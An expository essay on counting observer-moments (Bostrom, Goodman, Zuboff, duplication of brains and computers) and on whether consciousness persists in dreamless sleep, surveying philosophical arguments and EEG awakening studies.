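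The rule for when two observer-moments count as the same can't also determine your reference class, the set of moments you reason about. Bostrom shows that if the class contained only moments you can't distinguish from your own, some evidence would be worthless. Suppose there are three people in three rooms. On one theory, two have black beards and one has a white beard. On a rival theory, one has a black beard and two have white beards. The theories are equally likely to begin with, and you find that your own beard is black. If all three people are in your reference class, your observation had a chance of 2/3 on the first theory and 1/3 on the second, so the first is now twice as likely. If the class contains only moments indistinguishable from yours, everyone in it has a black beard on either theory, so your observation doesn't favor either one.

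### Goodman's repair

The philosopher Nelson Goodman, who made the puzzle about matching famous in *The Structure of Appearance* (1951), proposed that two qualities are the same exactly when everything that matches one also matches the other. In the example, 10 matches 10 and 11, 11 matches all three, and 12 matches 11 and 12. Each has a different set of matches, so there are three qualities with no overlap. Levy's phrase "any subjective test" may allow this, because the woman could distinguish 10 from 11 by comparing both with 12, which matches only 11.

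With this repair, whether two states are the same depends on what other states there are. If her brain were never in the 12 state, 10 and 11 would have identical lists and would count as one quality. The number of different moments she has tonight could then depend on a state she will be in next year. We could avoid this by including every state her brain could be in, but then the groups become too small. She can't tell a rate of 10 from anything between 8 and 12, or a rate of 10.1 from anything between 8.1 and 12.1, so those two rates have different lists. The same is true of any two different rates, however close, so the psychological rule would count a new moment whenever the rate changed at all, just as the physical rule does.

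Structuralists accept that the quality of an experience depends on its relations to others. Clark (2000), in *A Theory of Sentience*, takes a similar view and argues that people can experience orange without noticing its relations to red and yellow. Clark compares this to the weight of a bag of groceries, which drops slightly at high tide with no change in the contents, even though weight seems to belong to the bag alone. Clark also points out that a map of qualities always describes the experimenter's sample of stimuli, and that a larger sample may require more dimensions.

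The sharp threshold in the example is a simplification. People shown the same pair of colours repeatedly sometimes say they match and sometimes say they don't, so researchers measure discrimination statistically. Kistler (2013), in *Colours and Appearances as Powers and Manifestations*, notes that over many trials people can do better than chance at distinguishing two colours they often judge to be equal. The claim that someone can't tell two colours apart is therefore unclear unless we specify the number of attempts, and a single observer-moment is too short for more than one.

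### Does "looks the same" really fail to be transitive?

Kistler describes a paradox that arises if things that look the same share one appearance. Suppose three pieces of cloth, A, B and C, differ slightly in colour, so that A looks the same as B, B looks the same as C, but A looks different from C. A and B then share an appearance, and so do B and C. If B has only one appearance, all three pieces must share it, which is impossible because A and C look different. The philosopher David Armstrong concluded that there are no such things as appearances, understood as inner items with colours of their own.

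A less drastic answer is that B has more than one appearance. A colour's surroundings affect how it looks, so B may look slightly different beside A than beside C. Kistler develops this answer by treating a colour as a power to produce different appearances in different contexts. *A Note on the Phenomenal Sorites* (2012) argues that a modified form of non-transitivity remains even after we allow for context.

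Fara (2001), in *Phenomenal Continua and the Sorites*, argues that looking the same is transitive. If it were not, she argues, we would have to give up truisms such as "if two things look the same and one looks red, so does the other". Chuard and Corry, in *Looks Non-transitive!*, reply with an example of three patches in which the first and last look different, although both look the same as the middle one. All three can look red, so the truism can still hold. Deutsch (2005), in *Intentionalism and intransitivity*, goes further and holds that even having the same phenomenal character is not transitive.

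Farkas (2006), in *Indiscriminability and the Sameness of Appearance*, distinguishes whether two experiences are alike from whether the subject has any evidence that they differ, two questions the others tend to treat as one. Suppose someone looks at thirty patches one at a time, going from blue to purple, and judges each to look the same as the one before. At least one of these judgments must be wrong. Farkas attributes the error to the limits of memory. People remember "a darkish green" but not the exact shade, which is why they take a piece of curtain to the shop. On this account, sameness of appearance is transitive, but people's judgments about it are not.

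This distinction matters more for observer-moments than for pieces of cloth, because nobody can lay two of her own moments side by side. The woman has to compare her present moment with a memory of an earlier one. If Farkas is right, two of her moments can differ in what they are like without her being able to tell, so counting by phenomenal content can give a larger number than counting by what she could tell apart. Comparing her moments by what she knows in each raises another problem. In dreamless sleep, she knows nothing that rules out her being awake and reading, so a one-way test would count the two moments as the same. Farkas therefore requires the test to work in both directions, since a reader does know something that rules out dreamless sleep.

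### Two brains in the same state

Suppose someone builds an exact copy of the woman's brain and feeds it the same signals as hers. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether there are then two experiences or one. Supervenience implies only that if there are two, they are exactly alike. Duplication is the view that there are two, and unification is the view that there is one, which both brains support. Whether there are two people is a separate question, because one person might have two identical experiences at once, or two people might share one experience.

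Bostrom argues for Duplication from its consequences. If someone copies a brain that is in severe pain, the copying adds a second severe pain on Duplication but none on Unification, so anyone who objects to the copying because of the suffering it causes should reject Unification. Unification also implies that torturing a person would add no pain if a brain in exactly the resulting state already existed elsewhere, which Bostrom finds far-fetched. Random physical processes have some chance of producing a brain in any given state, so if the universe is infinite, as cosmological data suggest it may be, every possible human brain state almost certainly occurs somewhere. On Unification, nobody could then cause any pain or pleasure.

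List member Bruno Marchal, in *Re: Bostrom Paper*, called this argument about the infinite universe "wishful thinking". Marchal thought the defence of Duplication was valid if one assumes physicalism, but explained differently why ethics survives when every experience occurs. On Marchal's view, measure belongs to whole histories of computation rather than single moments, and some histories are rarer than others relative to where a person is now. Marchal conceded that this still requires an explanation of why people don't find themselves in wildly irregular histories.

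Duplication doesn't remove every difficulty about infinity, because adding one pain to infinitely many leaves the total infinite. But under Duplication, a torturer still causes a pain that would not otherwise have existed, which is all Bostrom's argument requires.

The other main argument concerns evidence. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at about 2.7 kelvin. Suppose that the true value is either 2.7 or 3.1, and that 999 in every 1,000 observers read the true value while one mistakenly reads the other. On Duplication, readings of 2.7 are 999 times as common if the true value is 2.7 as they would be if it were 3.1, so our reading is strong evidence for 2.7. On Unification, a universe big enough to contain every possible experience contains exactly one of each, whatever the temperature is. Experiences of reading 2.7 are equally common on both hypotheses,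 so our reading doesn't favor either one. Bostrom adds that it wouldn't help if there were more possible ways of experiencing a reading of 2.7 than of 3.1, because there would be more whatever the true temperature was.

Members of the everything-list had run into a version of this problem in 1999. In a thread headed *consciousness based on information or computation?*, one of them held that it matters only whether a program runs, not how many times. Dai objected that if everything exists, every experience would have the same measure under that view, so there could be only finitely many experiences, because infinitely many equal shares can't add up to 1. The reply was that measure might vary for reasons other than the number of copies.

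A supporter of Unification could build on that reply by giving each experience a weight equal to the number of brains that have it. *Observation Selection Theory* already includes a formula with weights, which Bostrom meant mainly for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics. This would give the same probabilities as Duplication, so we could no longer use arguments about evidence to decide between the two views. But the Unifier would then have to say whether a pain with a weight of 2 is worse than one with a weight of 1. Commenters on *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* similarly asked whether they doubted that two identical streams of experience are really two, or only that two are twice as valuable as one.

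Bostrom also thinks Unification is odd in itself. If it were true, a brain might start producing experience at 10:32 p.m. because it had entered a state no other brain had ever been in, and stop at 10:34 when it entered one that another brain had been in. Whether you felt a needle in your finger would depend on what existed in galaxies that could never affect you.

### Zuboff's case for one experience

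Bostrom found only one explicit defence of Unification, by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. In *One Self*, Zuboff (1990) imagines your brain at one end of an operating table and a perfect duplicate at the other, with electrodes giving both the same input. A scientist swaps matching quarters of the two brains, one pair at a time and each instantly, until all four have been exchanged. No single swap seems to move you. Yet the result is the same as if the scientist had picked up both brains and exchanged them, and in that case we would say that you had moved. Zuboff concludes that there was one subject and one experience all along, occurring in both places.

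Zuboff compares an experience to a novel. A shop with two copies of *Huckleberry Finn* still has only one novel, with one Huck in it. If someone tears both copies in half and swaps the first halves, the copies are different but the novel is the same. On this view, an experience is a pattern that exists as long as something somewhere realizes it, so death in one place doesn't end it if the same pattern continues elsewhere. Zuboff eventually concluded that all conscious beings are one person. Closer To Truth's *Zuboff's Universalism* cites a 2024 restatement of the view.

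Bostrom replies that the swaps do not undermine Duplication. At every stage there are two lumps of brain matter, each with an experience, so there are two experiences throughout. The number is the same whether we say that the brains changed places or that they stayed put and exchanged all their material. This seems right. The swaps make it hard to say which experience is yours, but that is a question about identity over time, and we can be unsure of the answer while being sure that there are two experiences.

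Zuboff also argues from probability. Your existence was extremely unlikely if it required one particular sperm cell to reach one particular egg in every generation of your ancestors, but certain if any conscious being would have been you. Zuboff compares this to finding a thousand coins on the floor, all showing heads, which is much better evidence for two-headed coins than for fair ones. But the argument is about persons, and even if it succeeded, a single person could still be having two identical experiences in two brains.

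Some members of the everything-list doubted that two brains could stay identical. Nerve cells are noisy, so two unconnected brains would diverge within seconds. This is a good objection to the brain example, but most of Bostrom's argument uses deterministic computers, which can run the same program on the same input for as long as they keep working.

### Splitting a computer in two

If a second brain brings a second experience, the second experience must begin at some point in the copying. To find that point, Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wires that runs a program for a mind and the virtual world it lives in, and assumes that running this program produces experience. An engineer then splits the computer lengthwise:

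1. Current flows along each wire as the program runs.
2. The engineer imagines a flat plane running along the middle of each wire. No current happens to cross it.
3. The engineer puts a thin sheet of insulation where the plane was.
4. The engineer cuts through the insulation, moves the halves far apart, and adjusts the power so that each half has the original current and voltage.

After the engineer has done the same to the memory and the logic gates, there are two computers running the same program. An imaginary plane can't have created a second experience, and the last step only moves apart computers that were already working separately. So the second experience must begin when the engineer adds the insulation.

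No current was crossing the plane, so the insulation changes only what would have happened in other circumstances. Before it was added, if something had blocked the upper half of a wire, the current would have gone through the lower half. Now it can't, and each half could respond to different inputs without affecting the other. Bostrom infers that such counterfactual facts help to determine how many minds there are. Someone who agrees with Maudlin that experience depends only on physical activity can't accept this, because the activity is the same before and after. They would have to say either that the uncut computer already had two experiences, or that there is still only one when the halves are in different cities.

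The engineer could also insulate the computer a bit at a time. If each logic gate had a double but the currents rejoined after every gate, there would be no second experience, since one gate does too little to support one. If the currents stayed separate for longer stretches, at some point a single stretch would be enough to produce a fragment of experience, and that fragment would then occur twice. *The Anthropic Trilemma* describes someone whose program runs redundantly on several processors. On Bostrom's account, the number of experiences should depend on whether the processors combine their results after every operation or run for long stretches alone.

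### Less than one experience

The insulation could instead be leaky. Bostrom models it as a set of random devices, each of which lets a signal cross with probability P. If P is 1, there is in effect no insulation, and if P is 0, the halves are completely separate. If P is high and the devices switch often, signals will usually cross in many places, but in a very unlikely run every device might happen to block throughout. The two halves would then never have affected each other. Bostrom suspects that running a program requires some reliability. If so, there would be a second experience only to some degree, because reliability comes in degrees.

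The same problem arises with one computer. Suppose it has gates that each give the right output 99% of the time. The chance of 1,000 operations without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. In an error-free run, the computer passes through exactly the states that a reliable one would. With perfect gates there would certainly be an experience, and with gates whose outputs were random there would be none, even if every output happened to be right. Bostrom thinks it implausible that the experience suddenly appears at an exact level of reliability. He concludes that the amount of experience increases smoothly with reliability, so a system could have 0.85 of an experience.

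An experience feels no different when there is less of it. A pain that drops from 1 unit to 0.3 hurts just as much, and there is less pain only in the sense that there is less when one person has it than when two people do. Bostrom uses this to criticize an argument by Chalmers. If a surgeon replaced someone's neurons one by one with chips that did the same job, the person would go on reporting bright reds. Chalmers found it implausible that the reds could fade to a dull pink without the person noticing, and inferred that the chips would preserve the experience. Bostrom points out that the experience could instead shrink in quantity while staying just as bright, so the person would have no change to notice. This weakens Chalmers's argument, though his conclusion could still be true.

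Alternatively, there may be no fact about whether an unreliable computer runs the program. Bostrom responds that fractions of an experience would then be a way to make our idea of a mind more precise. They would be useless under a psychological rule, since no subjective test could distinguish a whole experience from 0.3 of one. Under a physical rule, they could serve as weights, but Bostrom gives no formula for calculating them.

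### How long does a moment last?

Bostrom thinks the length of a moment doesn't matter if all moments are equally long, and the amnesiac who spends two hours in one room and one in another shows why. If each moment lasts five seconds, he has 1,440 moments in the first room and 720 in the second. If each lasts five minutes, he has 24 and 12, and if each lasts an hour, he has 2 and 1. The chance that he is in the first room is two-thirds in every case. The moments still have to be short enough for the problem, so hour-long moments wouldn't work if he changed rooms every ten minutes.

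In a footnote, Bostrom wonders whether thoughts might be a more basic unit than stretches of time, and whether clearer or more intense moments should count for more. If either were true, equal length would not be enough for two observer-moments to count the same, because one minute may contain more thoughts than the next, or be clearer or more intense.

Members of the everything-list considered how long a moment lasts by asking whether every state of a digital brain would be an observer-moment. One member doubted this, since the machine might have to take a step every billionth of a second, and nobody has a new thought that often. One conscious state would correspond to something like a million successive machine states, and these groups could overlap. The billion states the machine passes through in one second contain 1,000 groups if the groups follow one another end to end, but 999,000,001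 if a new group starts at every step.

The choice makes almost no difference in the amnesiac's case, because two hours contain about twice as many groups as one hour on either method. Counting states causes a problem when we compare machines. Suppose another machine simulates the same brain at the same speed, but in steps half as long. If each step were a moment, this machine would have twice as many moments with the same experience. Counting by subjective time, as Bostrom suggested, avoids this problem.

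Another suggestion is that a moment is a pattern of activity that the brain roughly repeats until a strong enough input tips it into a different one. Moments would then have natural boundaries but vary in length, so it would matter whether one counted them equally or weighted them by duration.

The brain may also divide experience into moments by itself. *Indiscriminability and Experience of Change*, an article in *The Philosophical Quarterly*, discusses what it calls the "zoëtrope conception", after a toy in which a spinning drum makes still pictures seem to move. On this conception, an experience of change is a series of very brief experiences, none of which presents any change. If it is correct, there is a smallest unit of experience to count. If experience is instead continuous, people can divide it wherever they like.

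Vision scientists have looked for signs of such frames. Wheels in films sometimes seem to turn backwards because the camera takes separate pictures. In 1996, Dale Purves and colleagues reported that people can also see a rotating pattern reverse in steady light, without a camera. Some researchers took this as evidence that the brain samples the world in snapshots. But in 2004, Keith Kline, Alex Holcombe and David Eagleman showed people two identical moving patterns side by side and found that the patterns usually seemed to reverse at different times. Snapshots of the whole visual field would have made them reverse together. Kline and his colleagues attributed the reversals to competition between cells that respond to opposite directions of motion.

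In 2016 Michael Herzog, Thomas Kammer and Frank Scharnowski combined the two views. They proposed that the brain processes its input almost continuously and unconsciously, and that conscious perceptions arise only at intervals of up to 400 milliseconds. With one perception every 400 milliseconds, a waking hour would contain 9,000. Each perception could still present movement, because a brain state can represent how long something took without lasting that long itself. The woman could then see the page turn in a perception that was itself unchanging. But on Noë and Thompson's view of seeing as an activity, her perception would have to last as long as she was looking.

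## Does experience stop in dreamless sleep?

Every method of dividing a waking hour into moments assumes that the hour is full of experience. At 2 a.m., when the woman in bed is asleep and not dreaming, there may be no experience to divide. Thompson, in *Dreamless Sleep, the Embodied Mind, and Consciousness*, calls this the default view: consciousness disappears in dreamless sleep and comes back when the sleeper wakes up or starts to dream. (This is Evan Thompson, who criticised the matching-content doctrine with Alva Noë.)

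Some people who hold the default view use it to define consciousness. Tononi wrote in 2008 that consciousness is "what vanishes every night when we fall into a dreamless sleep". Searle wrote that consciousness begins when we wake from a dreamless sleep and continues until we fall asleep again, die or go into a coma. These are good ways to explain what "consciousness" refers to, but they aren't evidence that dreamless sleep is unconscious. If "dreamless" means "without any experience", the default view is true by definition, and we still need to find out how much sleep is dreamless in that sense. If it means only "without dreams", the view could be false, because a sleeper might have experiences that aren't dreams.

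### The older arguments

Descartes thought that it is the nature of a mind to think, so a mind thinks for as long as it exists, including in the womb and in deep sleep. People don't remember these thoughts, but Descartes pointed out that they also forget many of the thoughts they have while wide awake.

John Locke replied in 1690 that every drowsy nod counts against this doctrine. He couldn't see how a man could think all night without ever being aware of it. If the sleeper was aware of his thoughts, but the man who woke up had no access to that awareness, Locke thought the two would be different persons. He also complained that people who believed in nightlong thinking had no evidence for it beyond their own definition of the mind.

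In the early 1700s, Leibniz defended a version of Descartes's view. He argued that a loud noise could never wake us unless we had some perception of its quiet beginning, just as a great pull could never break a rope unless smaller pulls stretched it a little. But he also held that we can perceive things without noticing that we do, so these faint perceptions need not be experiences in the sense Locke cared about. For example, a sleeping brain can register a sound without the sleeper hearing anything.

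Indian philosophers had debated the question many centuries earlier, and they started from what people say in the morning. The earliest version of the argument that Thompson knows of is in Vyāsa's commentary on the *Yoga Sūtras*, from the third or fourth century. It concerns people who wake up and say, "I slept peacefully and I did not know anything." It runs roughly like this:

1. When people wake from dreamless sleep, they know directly that they slept peacefully and knew nothing.
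2. They know this from memory, without having to infer it.
3. People can remember only what they have experienced.
4. So they experienced something during dreamless sleep.

Yoga and Advaita Vedānta philosophers accepted this argument. They held that dreamless sleep is a kind of consciousness without an object, and that people remember the absence of anything to know. Nyāya philosophers rejected step 2. They thought people infer that they knew nothing, so quickly that the inference feels like memory: "I was in a special state, and my senses and mind were shut down, so I must have known nothing."

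The Advaitins replied that failing to remember a period doesn't prove that one was unconscious during it. They also asked how people know that their senses and minds were shut down. If people infer this from having known nothing, the reasoning is circular. A Nyāya philosopher can now avoid this circularity by using an EEG, which can show that someone was in deep sleep without relying on anyone's memory. But concluding that the sleeper knew nothing still requires assuming that deep sleep is unconscious.

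Thompson considers the objection that people are bad judges of how they slept. People with insomnia, for example, often say they were awake when a recording shows they were asleep. Thompson answers that the Yoga argument requires only that some impressions of having slept peacefully could be true memories. That is correct, but it shows only that consciousness in dreamless sleep is possible. The woman could feel peaceful at 7 a.m. because of the state of her body at 7 a.m., and infer the rest from the clock.

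### Waking people up to ask

Researchers follow a sleeper's EEG, wake the sleeper at a chosen moment, and immediately ask what was going through his or her mind, rather than waiting until morning. In one of the first such studies, in 1937, Alfred Loomis and colleagues woke a sleeper from deep NREM sleep by twisting a doorknob. The sleeper reported that someone had made a noise like a train. Loomis and colleagues thought the dream had happened in the minute of lighter sleep between the noise and the report. A critic can still raise this objection against any single report.

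In the 1950s, the researchers who had recently discovered REM sleep concluded that this was when people dream. In one large study, people reported dreams after 80% of awakenings from REM sleep and only 7% of awakenings from NREM sleep. The psychologist David Foulkes then began asking "What was going through your mind?" instead of "What were you dreaming?", so that people would also mention thoughts and vague impressions. They reported experiences after up to 70% of awakenings from NREM sleep.

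Researchers now usually sort the answers into three categories:

- **Experience with recall.** The sleeper describes something, such as a conversation on a train or a thought about tomorrow's work.
- **Experience without recall.** The sleeper is sure that something was going on but can't say what. Researchers also call this a white dream.
- **No experience.** The sleeper remembers nothing and has no impression that there was anything to remember.

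Stucky (2025), in *We are the Sensors of Consciousness!*, reviewed 69 studies from 2000 to 2024 in which researchers woke healthy people and collected their reports. The averages were as follows:

| Sleep stage | Experience with recall | Experience without recall | No experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 84.9% | 10% | 2% |
| N2 | 53.2% | 22% | 35.9% |
| N3 | 50.8% | 28.9% | 21.1% |
| All NREM | 59.5% | 23.8% | 28% |
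| REM | 83.4% | 7.1% | 13.2% |

The rows don't add up to 100% because all 69 studies reported the first figure but only 22 reported the other two. People woken from NREM sleep usually report having had some experience. They deny having had any after roughly a quarter of awakenings, and sometimes after awakenings from REM sleep too.

If slow waves switch off experience, people woken from N3 should report no experience more often than people woken from N2, because N3 has far more slow waves. Stucky found no significant difference between the two stages, and the average rate was lower for N3. This is weak evidence that the stages are the same, since fewer researchers wake people from N3, and a small set of studies can miss a real difference. Wong, Herzog and colleagues (2025), in *A dream EEG and mentation database*, pooled 2,643 awakenings from 20 datasets and found that the odds of reporting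 an experience rather than none fell as NREM sleep deepened. So depth probably has some effect, but even in N3, people describe something after about half of awakenings.

### How the awakening changes the answer

Stucky also compared the studies' methods. People recalled an experience about 10 percentage points more often when researchers called their name than when an alarm woke them, and the difference was mostly in NREM sleep. They recalled experiences about 14 points more often at home than in a laboratory, and about 9 points less often in studies that lasted more than one day. Recall was almost the same whether researchers asked about dreams or about what was going through the person's mind.

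An alarm cannot change whether the sleeper had an experience before it went off. So if people report less after an alarm than after hearing their name, the alarm must be interfering with memory or reporting. Stucky concludes that many reports of having experienced nothing come from forgetting.

This goes a little further than the analysis allows. Stucky tested the alarm's effect only on experiences with recall. When an alarm drives out the details of a dream, the sleeper may still know that they dreamed, and would then report an experience without recall instead of no experience. The analysis also compares different studies, whose researchers may have differed in other ways. Still, the comparison makes it hard to treat any given percentage of reports of no experience as the percentage of sleep without experience.

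Reports also vary a lot from person to person. Stucky analysed 151 people whom researchers had woken at least three times from NREM sleep, and found that they differed more than chance would produce, after accounting for age, sex and study. The standard deviation in how often people reported no experience was 27 percentage points. In a 1959 study, people who remembered dreams on most mornings reported a dream after 53% of awakenings from NREM sleep, and people who seldom remembered dreams did so after 17%. Perhaps these people differ in how much they experience at night, or only in how well they remember it. The woman's own record as a dreamer would be ambiguous in the same way.

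### The posterior hot zone

It is unclear from people's reports whether experience stops in dreamless sleep, so researchers have looked for brain activity that could settle the question. *The neural correlates of dreaming* (Siclari, Baird and colleagues, 2017) compared brain activity in the same stage of sleep just before people reported an experience and just before they reported none. This is a better comparison than wakefulness against sleep, because many things besides consciousness change when a person falls asleep.

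Researchers recorded sleepers' EEG with 256 electrodes, woke them with a short alarm, and interviewed them over an intercom while they lay still with their eyes closed. One experiment woke 32 people a total of 233 times, and another woke 7 people, trained to report on their dreams, 815 times. When people reported an experience, the EEG before they woke showed less slow activity (1 to 4 cycles per second) at the back of the cortex than when they reported none. The researchers call this area, which includes the occipital lobe and part of the parietal lobe, the posterior hot zone. The difference appeared in both NREM and REM sleep, although the two look very different on an ordinary EEG.

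Siclari and colleagues attribute the result to slow waves, during which large groups of cells fall silent together and then fire together, interrupting the steady exchange of signals between areas. In their account, there is no experience when this happens at the back of the cortex, but there can be if that region is free of slow waves, even while they cross the rest of the brain. Tononi was the senior researcher, and the finding is consistent with integrated information theory (IIT), which also links experience to the back of the cortex.

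The content of the dreams was also linked to activity in particular brain areas. Fast activity increased before reports of dreams with faces, near the area that responds to faces in waking people. Dreams with speech were linked to activity near an area for understanding speech. These comparisons used data from the seven trained sleepers and less strict statistical tests than the main result. But they are evidence that people were describing their sleep rather than making up a story as they woke, as Loomis's explanation might suggest.

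In the last experiment, the researchers monitored the hot zone in seven new volunteers during NREM sleep and tried to predict in real time whether they would report an experience. They woke the volunteers when the activity crossed a threshold in one direction or the other. After the researchers discarded recordings with interference, 33 of their 36 predictions of an experience and 21 of their 26 predictions of no experience were correct, an overall accuracy of 87%.

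The 87% figure applies to moments that the researchers chose because the signal was unusually clear. Wong and colleagues tried to classify every suitable recording in the pooled database with a program using data from only three electrodes. Given one recording from before a report of an experience and one from before a report of none, the program correctly identified which was which about 59% of the time in NREM sleep and 70% of the time in REM sleep. Both results were better than the 50% expected from guessing, and a denser set of electrodes might improve them. But nobody could use such a program to decide whether the woman was having an experience at exactly 2 a.m.

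### The Dream Catcher experiment

In a stricter test, the people who analyse the recordings do not know the reports. For *The Dream Catcher experiment* (2020), Wong, Noreika and colleagues split into two teams. One team woke nine people from stages N2 and N3 and prepared 54 one-minute recordings, half from before a dream report and half from before a report of dreamless sleep. The other team, which included the philosopher Jennifer Windt and Naotsugu Tsuchiya, had to sort the recordings into these two groups using only the brain activity.

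They made five attempts, and the first team gave them more information after each one:

| What the analysts knew | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the individual recordings | 29 of 54 (54%) |
| Which recordings formed a pair, one dreaming and one dreamless, from the same person | 16 of 27 (59%) |
| Also which pairs came from the same person | 16 of 27 (59%) |
| Also which of a person's recordings were of the same kind | 4 of 9 (44%) |
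| All 27 recordings of each kind, without knowing which kind was which | 0 of 1 |

None of these results is better than chance. In the last attempt, the analysts only had to say which of two complete sets was the dreaming one. They used the differences that Siclari's team and another group had reported, and chose wrongly. In the first attempt, the program mostly sorted the recordings by person. Brain activity differs more between sleepers than it does within the same sleeper with and without a dream.

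The failure has several possible explanations. The sample was only nine people, and the researchers calculated that they could reliably have detected only a very large effect. They recorded from 29 channels, while Siclari used 256. They also used only static dreams, such as a single unmoving scene, so the difference between dreaming and not dreaming may have been slight.

Their most interesting explanation is that slow activity tracks the depth of NREM sleep, and that its link with dreaming is a by-product. Stage N2 covers a range of depths, and people report fewer dreams when woken from the deeper end. Researchers who wake people when slow activity drops, as Siclari's team did, therefore wake them from lighter sleep, when dream reports are more common anyway. When Wong and colleagues matched their dreaming and dreamless recordings for sleep stage, the difference in slow activity disappeared.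 This doesn't refute the hot zone hypothesis. If slow activity at the back of the cortex makes sleep both deep and dreamless, matching for depth removes the difference researchers are looking for.

### A marker of experience or of memory?

Ruby (2020) makes a more basic objection to the hot zone in *The Neural Correlates of Dreaming Have Not Been Identified Yet*. Siclari's team sorted the recordings by what people reported, so the brain activity they found correlates with remembering a dream. Some sleepers who reported nothing may have dreamed and forgotten. Something during the day sometimes brings back a dream that a person couldn't recall in the morning, so people can fail to report a dream that left a memory trace.

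Ruby adds that the part of the hot zone where the temporal and parietal lobes meet is involved in memory. People who often remember their dreams have more activity there than people who seldom do, both asleep and awake, and damage there can end dream reports. Ruby also lists 14 earlier studies that used repeated awakenings and got inconsistent results.

Siclari and colleagues tried to account for forgetting by studying white dreams, in which people report having dreamed but can't recall the content. The hot zone had less slow activity before white dreams than before reports of no experience, and about as much as before dreams that people could describe. White dreams differed from dreams with remembered content in fast activity in frontal and parietal areas. So reduced slow activity in the hot zone seems to accompany having an experience, whether or not the person can later say what it was.

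Comparing white dreams with reports of no experience is a good control for memory of the content, but not for memory as such. Someone who reports a white dream remembers that there was an experience. A sleeper who had the same experience and forgot even that would say "nothing" and be counted as having had no experience. The hot zone could therefore mark either experience or the formation of some minimal memory of it. Evidence from waking people favours experience, since many experiments that compare seen and unseen images also find a difference at the back of the cortex, and people in those experiments answer within seconds, which leaves little time to forget. But these experiments have the usual problems of relying on reports.

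### Experiences that aren't dreams

Researchers who write about sleep often call every experience during sleep a dream. Both of Wong's teams do this, and so did Siclari's. On this usage, a person who thinks "I must buy milk" in N2 sleep is dreaming. Windt, Nielsen and Thompson, in *Does Consciousness Disappear in Dreamless Sleep?* (2016), use a narrower definition. To dream, in their sense, is to have an immersive hallucination: the sleeper seems to be present in a world, here and now, and experiences it from a point of view. Any other experience during sleep counts as dreamless sleep experience. They distinguish three kinds:

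- **Isolated images and sleep thinking.** The sleeper sees a single static picture, feels a movement or has a thought, with no surrounding scene. These experiences are common at the start of sleep and in NREM sleep.
- **Perceptions and bodily sensations.** The sleeper feels a real pain or hears a real noise, and this makes up most of the experience.
- **Selfless and contentless states.** The sleeper is aware, but there are no images or thoughts, and no sense of being a self separate from the world.

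The categories can overlap. If the woman's foot hurts and she dreams that she is walking on stones, her experience is partly perception and partly hallucination. But the categories make it easier to see that sleep could be dreamless without being unconscious. On this definition, the woman could be in dreamless sleep at 2 a.m. and still be thinking about milk.

It is hard to tell from sleepwalkers' behaviour whether they are conscious. Some report experiences afterwards, though people often assume that sleepwalkers, who get up out of NREM sleep, are unconscious. One patient suddenly stood up in bed during N3 sleep with an arm raised, and later said that the roof had been collapsing and needed support. Cataldi, Stephan and colleagues (2024), in *Shared EEG correlates between non-REM parasomnia experiences and dreams*, recorded episodes of this kind and interviewed people straight afterwards.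 People described an experience after 56% of the episodes, said they had experienced something but could not recall what after 25%, and reported no experience after 19%. Activation at the back of the cortex preceded the experiences, much as it does in dreaming. In the episodes with no reported experience, the behaviour may have been automatic, or the sleepwalkers may have forgotten having an experience.

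A year earlier, in a reply to Thompson, Windt had described the conscious state with the least possible content as "pure subjective temporality". Someone in this state would experience only a "now", perhaps with a feeling of time passing, but no events. It would be hard to say what that observer-moment was a moment of. Thompson has suggested a different minimum, the bare feeling of being alive. Windt and colleagues leave open which description is better and whether some sleep is wholly unconscious.

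Windt and colleagues also propose a new reading of white dreams. A person who says "there was something, but I can't say what" has usually forgotten the details, but they conjecture that in some cases there never were any. The report would then accurately describe a state between unconsciousness and a richer experience, in which the person was aware but had no thoughts or images to recall.

### Asking about a bare sense of presence

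In *Immersive NREM2 dreaming preserves subjective sleep depth against declining sleep pressure*, Michalak, Marzoli and colleagues (2026) woke 44 healthy adults from N2 sleep 1,024 times over 196 nights. Participants described an experience after 432 awakenings (42%), said they had experienced something but couldn't recall it after 364 (36%), and reported no experience after 228 (22%).

When people reported no experience, the researchers then asked whether they had nevertheless felt present, meaning that they had felt alive or had been aware of the present moment or of time passing. People said yes in about half of these cases, leaving only about 11% of all awakenings as reports of complete unconsciousness. If the answers are right, healthy young adults are conscious during most of N2 sleep, which takes up about half the night.

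People who report only a sense of presence during sleep may be wrong. A yes-or-no question about feeling alive may invite a yes, and it is hard to be sure of having experienced nothing at all. Michalak and colleagues offer some evidence that the answers were meaningful. They asked participants to rate the depth of their sleep. Those who reported only a sense of presence gave the lowest ratings, while those who reported dreams, white dreams or unconsciousness gave clearly higher ones. If people had answered the question about presence at random, those who said yes and those who said no should have given similar ratings.

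A Nyāya philosopher would offer another explanation, that both answers are inferences rather than memories. People who wake up feeling that they slept lightly may infer that they were somewhat aware, and people who wake up feeling heavy may infer that they were unconscious. People who reported unconsciousness were also the sleepiest on waking, and sleepy people may be worse at remembering. An EEG difference between the two answers would help in interpreting them, but the main analyses of brain activity treated them as one group.

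The study's main finding was that the more vivid and absorbing people's dreams were, the deeper they felt their sleep had been. This makes it hard to treat a feeling of deep sleep as a sign that experience had stopped. Even with white dreams, people who thought they had forgotten a rich dream rated their sleep as deeper than people who had no such impression. Over the night, slow activity declined, as it normally does, but people rated their sleep as deeper and deeper while their dreams became more immersive. The study is correlational, so the dreams may not have caused the feeling. But people evidently feel they slept deeply both after absorbing dreams and when they report no experience, so the Yoga philosophers' "I slept peacefully" is weak evidence about whether the sleeper had been dreaming.

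White dreams fell into two groups, as Windt and colleagues might have hoped. In about 70% of cases, people had no impression of having forgotten something rich. Michalak and colleagues think that many white dreams are faint experiences that left little trace in memory. In the remaining 30% or so, people felt that they had had a detailed dream, and forgetting is the natural explanation.

### Objectless sleep and blank minds

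Some people say they can be aware in dreamless sleep and know at the time that they are asleep. Indian and Tibetan traditions describe meditation practices for cultivating this state, and experienced meditators sometimes call it "witnessing sleep". It would be the dreamless counterpart of a lucid dream, in which the dreamer knows they are dreaming. Windt and colleagues cite EEG studies that found more fast activity in such meditators' NREM sleep than in other people's. Fast activity also distinguishes lucid dreams from ordinary ones. But the difference between meditators and other people may come from years of practice, and it doesn't show that a meditator was aware at a given moment of the night.

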